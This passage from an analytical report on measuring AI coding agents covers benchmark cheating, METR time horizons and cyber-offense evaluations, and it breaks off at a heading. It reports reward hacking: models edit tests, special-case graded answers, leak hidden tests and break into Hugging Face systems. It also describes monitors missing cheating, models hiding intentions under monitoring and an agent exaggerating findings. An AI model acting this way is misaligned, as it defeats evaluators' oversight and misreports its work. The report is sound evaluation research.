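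GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting tasks, the rate was 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for OpenAI's o3, and the average across all eight models was 38%. Rates were lower on the shorter problems, where GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the one-off tasks. The Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including writing code that detected a test and returned the expected answer.

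The 76% figure is harder to interpret than the 54%. An agent might take a single changed test for the real requirement, since tests in working projects are sometimes more up to date than the descriptions. That explanation does not apply to the 54% figure, where two tests require opposite results.

It is not clear whether stronger models exploit graders more. In ImpossibleBench they generally did, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. *EvilGenie* (2025) also found that reward hacking declined among Anthropic's reasoning models, and that it was far more common on ambiguous problems than on clear ones.

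*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 30 systems from scratch. The agents could see tests of each separate feature, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. The paper treats the gap between the two scores as reward hacking. One agent, for example, wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that merely stored the answers to the visible tests. The gap was smaller for stronger models, but an honest agent that makes mistakes connecting the features will also have a gap, so the trend may only show that stronger models write better software.

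In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) reviews these studies and calls the evidence mixed. Rogero also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in METR's tests that METR did not consider its measurement of the model's ability robust.

### What the remedies cost

The cheapest remedy is to tell the agent not to take shortcuts. Ludwig and colleagues added an instruction to build the solution independently, without using the project's later code, its future history or remembered fixes. With the web open, attempted shortcuts fell to between 10% and 14% of runs. Scores fell to about the same level as when the researchers closed the web:

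| Model | Web open | Web closed | Web open, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80.6% | 71.2% | 73.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6% | 76.9% | 76.9% |

The remaining 10% to 14% is uncertain because the same three models served as the judges, and under the new instruction they agreed with human reviewers in only 77% to 89% of cases. An instruction also doesn't work for every model and task. In METR results from 2025 that Rogero reproduces, the reward-hacking rate was 80% both with the original prompt and after METR added "Please do not cheat".

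Sealing the test environment keeps an agent from looking up answers without relying on its cooperation. CAIS hid the project history and blocked GitHub for its SWE-Bench Pro runs, but warned that stronger models might find other ways around the test. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that removing the history fixed only the shallowest of several kinds of exploit. A sealed environment also removes the documentation and web search that engineers normally use, so the score may understate what an agent could do in an ordinary job.

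Blocking web access cannot stop a model from using answers it has memorised. When Ludwig and colleagues ran models with the default prompt and no web access, 15% to 26% of runs passed with the help of a shortcut. The researchers had already removed later code from the project history, so most of these passes probably relied on recall.

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from agents, cheating fell to almost zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. When agents could read the tests but not edit them, their scores on the original tasks recovered, though they could still cheat by writing code that recognised a test. Letting agents hand an impossible task to a human reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

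Newly written tasks leave agents with little to remember or look up. Ludwig and colleagues also used DeepSWE, whose makers describe its 113 tasks as original. With the default prompt and web access, agents tried shortcuts in 56% to 89% of runs, but only 3% to 8% of runs passed with the help of one. On SWE-bench, 36% to 72% of runs passed this way. Maintainers spent 40 hours on each FrontierCode task, which suggests that new tasks are slow to write. They also stop being new once their solutions circulate online.

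Private code offers longer protection against memorised answers. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks from codebases that the company licensed from working businesses. One task is to repair a billing service in which each business settles its tax differently and some customers are exempt. Claude Fable 5.1 had the best result, 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 33.8%. Each model attempted each task eight times, so the lead is four successes out of 80 attempts. If an agent always passed some tasks and always failed the others, the standard error of Fable's score would be about 15 percentage points.

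Real-SWE's tasks are also less fully specified than those in public benchmarks and depend on outside services. These differences may contribute to its low scores, so the scores do not prove that memory or look-up inflates results on public benchmarks. Because the tasks are private, outsiders cannot check the grading, as with FrontierCode. Testing a model on its developer's servers also exposes the private code to that developer.

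Reading transcripts can catch cheating that the other measures miss, but a long task can produce more text than people have time to read. Zhong and colleagues tested language models as monitors on transcripts known to contain cheating. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of cases on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks, which are closer to the work developers give agents.

### How a safety assessor should read cheating

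How much a looked-up answer should count towards a capability estimate depends on the risk. An agent that automates AI research would face problems with no published solution, so the score from a test without web access is the better guide. A criminal's agent would have web access, and its job might require only finding a known weakness and adapting someone else's code. An assessor of misuse therefore also needs the score from a test with web access. For both risks, tampering with a test adds nothing to an estimate of coding ability, though it may reveal some skill at getting around controls.

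Cheating is also evidence of propensity, but how strong that evidence is depends on the agent's instructions. Engineers routinely look up existing fixes, and the default prompt that Ludwig and colleagues used neither allowed nor forbade it. One added instruction stopped most of the attempts, so the high rates under the default prompt are stronger evidence of unclear instructions than of disobedience. The ImpossibleBench results are more worrying because the agents broke clear instructions to pass. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at the company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test.

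Researchers disagree about whether a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks (reward hacking) becomes less trustworthy in other ways. Rogero cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that had learned reward hacking also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute and found some of the same effects, which they report in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* found none in two other models, and describes the institute's effects as inconsistent, with rates of about 4% to 12% at most. Reward hacking is therefore a reason to test a model for wider misbehaviour, but it does not prove that the model will misbehave in other ways.

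A fall in detected cheating would not prove that a model cheats less. Rogero warns that training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions while it continues to cheat. Jain adds that agents sometimes realise they are being tested and may then behave differently. A developer that reports less cheating in a new model should therefore also report how much cheating its monitor misses. It could measure this on transcripts like those from ImpossibleBench, where every pass is known to involve cheating.

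## Measuring progress over time and recognising a jump

Safeguards take time to build, so a safety assessor needs to know how fast agents are improving as well as what they can do today. The obvious method, plotting the best score on a coding benchmark against time, covers only a short period because benchmarks soon fall out of use. OpenAI, for example, used SWE-bench Verified for about a year and a half and recommended SWE-Bench Pro for less than five months.

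A trend line cannot simply continue from one benchmark to the next, because a percentage score depends on the tasks. A chart that joined the original SWE-bench to SWE-bench Verified, or Terminal-Bench 3.0 to 4.0, would show large gains for models that had not changed.

Percentages are hard to compare even within one benchmark. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI research has no scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. A higher score suggests that one model is better than another, but not by how much. Every benchmark also saturates, meaning that scores get so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates stronger from weaker models. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out that nobody can forecast the scores of much stronger future models, because the tests that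 would challenge them do not exist yet.

### From scores to hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) proposed a different unit, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in that human working time, at which its success rate is 50%. When the tasks become too easy for models, METR can add longer ones and keep the same scale.

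By early 2026 METR's suite had 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it pays to attempt them have about five years of relevant experience on average. They usually get the same instructions as the agents and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. For tasks without a reliable human time, METR uses an estimate.

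The agent then attempts each task about eight times, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones. METR fits it against the logarithm of task length, so the step from one minute to two counts the same as the step from one hour to two. METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, gives a formula that simplifies to

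P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%. The horizon for any other success rate *p* is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These two numbers are enough to recover the whole curve:

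- For *p* = 80%, the second formula gives 27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/β). The slope is therefore β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) = 1.386 / 2.371 = 0.585.
- On a two-hour task, (120/289)^0.585 = 0.598, so the predicted success rate is 1/1.598, or about 63%.
- On an eight-hour task, (480/289)^0.585 = 1.345, so the predicted success rate is 1/2.345, or about 43%.

The slope is shallow. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third, so making a task four times as long lowers the success rate by only 20 percentage points. By the same curve, Opus 4.5 would complete one in five tasks of about 52 hours, but METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours on which to check this.

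A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a five-hour horizon does not mean the agent runs for five hours. The horizon also doesn't apply to every five-hour job, because METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and its human testers are closer to a new freelancer than to an engineer who knows the project. Even among tasks of the same length, an agent's chance of success varies. GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that were one and a half to three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

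### The series and its doubling times

METR (2026) published *Time Horizon 1.1* in January, after enlarging the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It gave these values, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon, in minutes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
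| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 101 | 58–170 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached 11 hours 59 minutes. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

METR summarises such a series by its doubling time, the number of days in which the horizon doubles. The answer depends on the starting year and on the task set:

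| Models included | Older suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two values in the top row agree partly because METR did not retest the models from before 2023 and used their old values in both.

These doubling times give very different forecasts. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the horizon a year later would be about 19 hours if it doubled every 196 days, about 37 hours if it doubled every 131 days, and about 92 hours, or more than two working weeks, if it doubled every 89 days. A METR researcher who used the slowest rate had expected somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the researcher called forecasts made a month earlier much too conservative.

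A later starting year captures a recent change of pace but leaves fewer models to fit, so one unusual model has more influence. The new task suite also made the trend steeper without any change in the models. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the data do not settle which growth curve is right, so a forecast several years ahead depends heavily on the forecaster's choice of curve.

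Errors in the human times affect the doubling time much less than they affect individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts, small numbers of testers, and tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two testers could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes half as long as METR believes, every horizon halves and the rate of growth stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. METR may have introduced such an error by having stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

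Equal doublings may still not represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates from the data how a task's difficulty for agents rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the rise from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have come from crossing this easy stretch. That does not explain the roughly twelvefold rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 in the following year, which took place beyond it.

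### The correction of March 2026

A mistake in METR's software inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The software penalised steep slopes when fitting the curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task. METR removed the effect of the penalty on 3 March 2026, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The values in the January table predate this correction, but the figure of 11 hours and 59 minutes for Opus 4.6 includes it.

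In the post about the correction, METR also examined whether other reasonable choices would change the results. One experiment replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes. This improved the model's record but lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and the shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the failures also almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

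Fitting other curve shapes lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35%. Correcting for noise in the human completion times might lower them by about 30%, although METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. Most of these alternative estimates fall within the published intervals, which often range from half the original estimate to double it. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of its statistical choices.

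### The ceiling and the three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

Opus 4.6's time horizon was sensitive to these choices because it was close to the length of the suite's longest tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, and used estimates for the others. A horizon far above 16 hours therefore comes mostly from extending the curve beyond the data. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

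OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then exposed a different weakness. When METR (2026) tested it in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same harness. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

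- Counting the cheating attempts as failures, which is METR's normal rule, gave 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

None of these treatments gives METR the measurement it wanted. Counting every such attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, and counting it as a success overstates it, as with the looked-up fixes in Cursor's audit. Discarding the attempts left no data for several long tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model. The remaining data gave the upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, which is too high to be useful.

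METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far more capable than competing models, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible fallback for a model that looks ordinary, but an assessor cannot use the trend to tell whether a model has departed from it.

METR has since added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the old suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models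 are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. A single horizon therefore cannot describe both kinds of work, and a model's horizon on automatically graded tasks is weak evidence of how soon agents will be able to do work that nobody can grade quickly.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a cross-check

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* gives a second view of the trend by combining scores from many benchmarks into one scale, using models that have been tested on several of them. If a model scores 90% on an old test and 20% on a new one, the new test is evidently harder, and with enough such overlaps Epoch can estimate how much harder. It can then place a later model that was run only on the new test on the same scale as earlier models.

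A shortage of long tasks affects the index less than METR's suite, because new benchmarks can replace saturated ones. The index still has the faults of the benchmarks it includes, such as contamination and undetected cheating. A point on the index also has no plain meaning, unlike an hour of human work.

On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. The pace since 2024 had been about 15 points a year, so through September the index showed no break from that trend in 2026. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174. The trend before Astra, 15 points a year from GPT-5, would have put the best score at about 169 by then, so Fable 5.2 was about five points, or four months of progress, ahead.

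Five points may not mean much until more models follow. Epoch has also changed how it calculates the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a version with better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Anyone comparing scores from different editions should first recalculate them all by the same method.

The acceleration looks larger on Anthropic's own version of the index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR examined the company's internal data between August and October 2026 and found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). This is consistent with the steady public index, because Anthropic's version follows one company and includes models it had not released.

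Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own caveats, which weaken the finding. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

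### Telling a jump from an ordinary rise

A jump is a result well above what the earlier trend predicted for that date. A large gain over the previous model is not enough, because if a company releases nothing for a year, its next model should be far ahead of the last one even if progress is steady.

The departure also has to be larger than the noise. Opus 4.6 on its own was weak evidence of a jump from either trend, although it came only 73 days after Opus 4.5 and raised the horizon from about 5 hours to 12. Over 73 days, the slow trend (doubling every 196 days) predicts a rise to about 6.5 hours, and the fast trend (doubling every 89 days) predicts about 8.8. If the interval around 12 hours extends from half to double, it runs from 6 to 24 hours and includes both predictions. For Mythos Preview, in early April 2026, the slow trend predicts about 8 hours, just below the 8.5-hour lower limit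 of the model's interval, and the fast trend predicts about 14. The result is some evidence against the slow trend but none against the fast one.

In *Time horizon limitations*, METR (2026) warns that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Its earlier assessments had the same problem. For example, METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max "on-trend" at 162 minutes, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes. The upper end is a little more than double the estimate, so the model could have been about seven months ahead of the slow trend. Testing many models also produces false alarms by chance. Out of 40 models exactly on trend, about one would appear above the upper limit of a 95% interval.

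A jump in general ability should appear across different kinds of tasks. When METR left out its public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks in which the agent tries to make a program perform as well as possible. METR thinks the scores were legitimate, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks. The model may simply be very good at that kind of work, so the 12-hour horizon may overstate its general ability.

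Absolute horizons vary a great deal between fields. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended METR's method to other kinds of task, such as self-driving. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for tasks that require an agent to read a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. An assessor should therefore compare growth between fields and not expect the horizons to match. The UK AI Security Institute's separate horizon for cyber tasks allows one such comparison.

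Companies can also measure progress on their everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate on real research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to the two rates for each month, with each group of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. Both are far below the 16 hours that METR reported for Mythos Preview, but the increase implies a doubling time of about five months, well within the range of METR's trends. These horizons are rough, because each curve is fitted to only two rates and the March horizon is shorter than any of the tasks.

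Naam reads OpenAI's data less favourably in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80% success, the horizon on the company's real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than extending METR's chart would predict. The two readings are compatible, because agents may be succeeding more often on long tasks while still failing too many short ones for the 80% horizon to grow quickly.

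Someone also has to read the transcripts before anyone announces a jump. METR's highest reading for GPT-5.6 Sol is more than 20 times its lowest, and the two differ only in how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated. Under the slow trend, a 20-fold increase would take more than two years.

Finally, models have to be compared in the same setup. When METR moved from its own testing software to Inspect, it ran several models in both on the same tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. These differences were well within the confidence intervals, but a 34% gain by a new model could easily be reported as news. METR's update to its task set had raised GPT-5's horizon by more than 34%. Evaluators can avoid this problem by rerunning older models in the new setup, as METR did with 14 of them, so that old and new models are tested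 in the same way.

### A step or a faster rate

A departure from trend that passes these tests may be a one-time step or a change in the rate of progress. After a step, progress continues at the old rate, so if a new model is four months ahead of trend, its successors a year later will still be about four months ahead. If the rate has doubled, they will be about 16 months ahead, and a developer that planned its safeguards around the old trend will have half the time it expected.

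One new model cannot show whether progress jumped once or sped up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the public models alone can support a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. A faster rate fits better when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Those models gave METR several more data points after Mythos, which METR could use only because Anthropic had let it examine internal data.

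## From coding skill to cyber misuse

A jump in coding ability is a warning sign only if a dangerous ability rises with it. The most likely one is the ability to break into computers, because attackers and programmers both work with code. A vulnerability is a fault in a program that lets someone do something the program should prevent, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of one. An agent looking for vulnerabilities would start much as an agent repairing Django's newline fault does, by reading the code until something looks wrong and then running it to check.

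The argument from coding scores to cyber risk has four steps:

1. To do well on agentic coding benchmarks, a model must read unfamiliar code, debug it, use tools and keep going through many failed attempts.
2. Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities takes the same skills.
3. Training that improves these skills for one purpose therefore improves them for the other, whether or not the developer intends it.
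4. A large rise in coding scores is thus a reason to expect a rise in offensive ability, even if nobody has tested for it yet.

Coding and cyberattacks require overlapping skills, but attacks also require specialist knowledge, such as how a browser manages its memory. A model could become a better programmer without acquiring that knowledge, so evaluators have to measure how much coding skill carries over to attacks.

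### What Anthropic says about Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, state that the company did not explicitly train the model for this. They attribute the ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of the restricted release, likewise credits the model's "strong agentic coding and reasoning skills".

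Mythos Preview exploited software vulnerabilities far more often than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to exploit known vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment. In another test, on about 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos Preview gained full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 did not gain full control of any.

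This account is consistent with the argument but does not prove it. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's training data, which may have included a lot of security material even without explicit training in hacking. Coding, reasoning and autonomy also improved together, so the results are not enough to tell how much of the gain came from coding.

Coding measurements also would not have predicted the size of the jump in exploits. METR's time horizon rose from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to at least 16 for an early version of Mythos Preview, roughly in line with the faster of its trends, while the number of Firefox exploits rose about ninetyfold. One possible reason is that every step of an exploit has to work. If an exploit has ten steps, a model that completes each step 60% of the time will finish about 0.6% of its attempts, while one that completes each step 95% of the time will finish about 60%.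 Real steps are not independent, and an agent can retry a failed one, but a moderate general improvement could still produce a very large improvement in offensive capability. Coding scores might then rise steadily, with no visible change at the point where exploits begin to work.

### Whether better coders are better hackers

Early evidence supported a link between coding ability and the ability to exploit software. *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) found that models with strong general coding ability, such as GPT-4, did best on its exploit challenges, although none did well. Larger models also seemed to do better, so coding ability may not have been the cause.

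Training a model specifically for software engineering has given much less encouraging results. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) tested two models with such training on three hacking benchmarks. The smaller one solved nothing and often failed to follow instructions. The larger one did worse on every benchmark than a general-purpose model of the same size. Models with this training also struggled on *CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark of 1,507 real vulnerabilities. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta's coding-focused model solved 25% of Cybench's 40 hacking challenges, while comparable models solved 17% to 27%.

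Most of these models were small, and all were far weaker than Mythos Preview, so they are weak evidence about frontier models. But they count against the simplest version of the argument, that any training that raises coding scores also makes a model better at hacking. General skill at reasoning and at long tasks, which coding benchmarks measure only in part, is more likely to be what carries over.

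No published study appears to have correlated coding scores with cyber scores across many models. The nearest evidence is Epoch AI's comparison of 17 benchmarks of various kinds, which found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on one kind of test is therefore a fair guide to its rank on another, though the medians are not specific to coding and hacking. Even a high correlation between those two would not establish the cause, because developers tend to improve many abilities at once from one model to the next.

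### AISI's simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests hacking ability directly in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an agent attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over completely. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours.

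AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete this range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving with more tokens at that limit.

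AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be chance. But the newer version was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. This makes a real improvement more likely than the first result alone suggests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

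### The cyber time horizon

AISI also calculates a time horizon for hacking, using shorter tasks that each test a particular skill. This measure works like METR's, but AISI reports it mainly at 80% success. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable across models, although this understates what recent models can do. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

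In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon doubled every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. This raises the implied growth in a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but it is uncertain by how much. Only six of the tasks take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI could not say whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend, the same difficulty METR faced with software.

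For comparison, AISI calculated from METR's data that the software horizon at 80% success had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. The two rates are close, as one would expect from the skill-transfer argument. The two abilities had also risen together before that. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that models went from under 5% success on hour-long software tasks in late 2023 to over 40%, while in hacking they advanced from apprentice-level tasks in 2023 to some expert-level ones in 2025. Still, two abilities can grow at similar speeds without one causing the other, for example if developers deliberately train for both.

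Cyber ability and general ability also diverged in spring 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI's index of general ability showed no similar break that year, at least through September. An assessor tracking only the general index would have missed much of the change in cyber ability.

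### How far agents get with a known vulnerability

Many cyber benchmarks count a crash as a success, but crashing a program is much easier than making it run an attacker's own code. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests how far each model gets from the first to the second. It uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, with its normal defences switched on.

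The agent receives a short description of the vulnerability and the patch that fixed it. It then has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one action. Lee and Brumley divided the path to a full exploit into 16 abilities, grouped in five levels, and wrote programs to check each one. The checks use new random values each time, so an agent cannot pass by claiming success or reusing an old answer.

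Each model had three attempts at each of the 41 vulnerabilities. The table gives the number of vulnerabilities on which each selected model reached each stage at least once. The sandbox is a barrier inside V8 meant to contain the damage if something goes wrong.

| Model | Ran the faulty code | Triggered the fault | Gained some control inside the sandbox | Got past the sandbox | Ran its own code |
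|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 37 to 27 at triggering faults and by 18 to 0 at the last stage, where a model runs its own code. A test that counted only triggered faults would have made the gap look modest. GPT-5.5 did run its own code on one vulnerability when Lee and Brumley put it in OpenAI's Codex CLI harness, which also reduced the average cost of an attempt from $51 to $10. Mythos Preview cost $204 per attempt. Part of its lead may come from doing more computation in each turn, but the other models often stalled before using all their turns.

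In these results, a good coding score was also a poor guide to this ability. Opus 4.7 did better than the other eight models on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild whole programs, but it did not get past V8's sandbox in any of these runs. It did so for one vulnerability in a separate set of runs, in which the harness sent it reminders, such as to submit what it had. All the models in the table could find the faulty code when given the patch. They differed in the later stages, which ordinary coding benchmarks do not test.

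ExploitBench covers only the second half of an attack, since the agent does not have to find the vulnerability. Some of the exploits could have been in the models' training data, although the set includes vulnerabilities with no public exploit, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. Anthropic and OpenAI let the researchers use their models for free, and the researchers say they did the analysis independently.

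The evidence of a jump is weaker for finding vulnerabilities than for exploiting them. Epoch AI followed 21 organisations and found that recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage to organisations searching their own software, so more searching may explain part of the rise. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used program that several AI tools had already checked. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding faults than the earlier tools.

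### The espionage campaign of 2025

People used coding agents to break into computers before Mythos Preview existed. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for espionage against about 30 organisations. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work, with people choosing the targets and approving a few important decisions. This was deliberate misuse by people, unlike the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

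Much of the account comes only from Anthropic. Security researchers complained that the company had published no technical evidence that would let others confirm the attacks, and some doubted that the agent had worked as independently as Anthropic claimed. China rejected the accusation. Anthropic reported that the agent exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

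If the account is broadly right, it supports part of the skill-transfer argument. The group used a product sold for ordinary programming and, according to Anthropic, relied mainly on existing hacking tools rather than new exploits. The agent ran those tools, interpreted the results and kept going, much as an agent does in Terminal-Bench. A model may therefore be useful to attackers well before it can do what ExploitBench measures.

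### Direct tests, defenders and refusals

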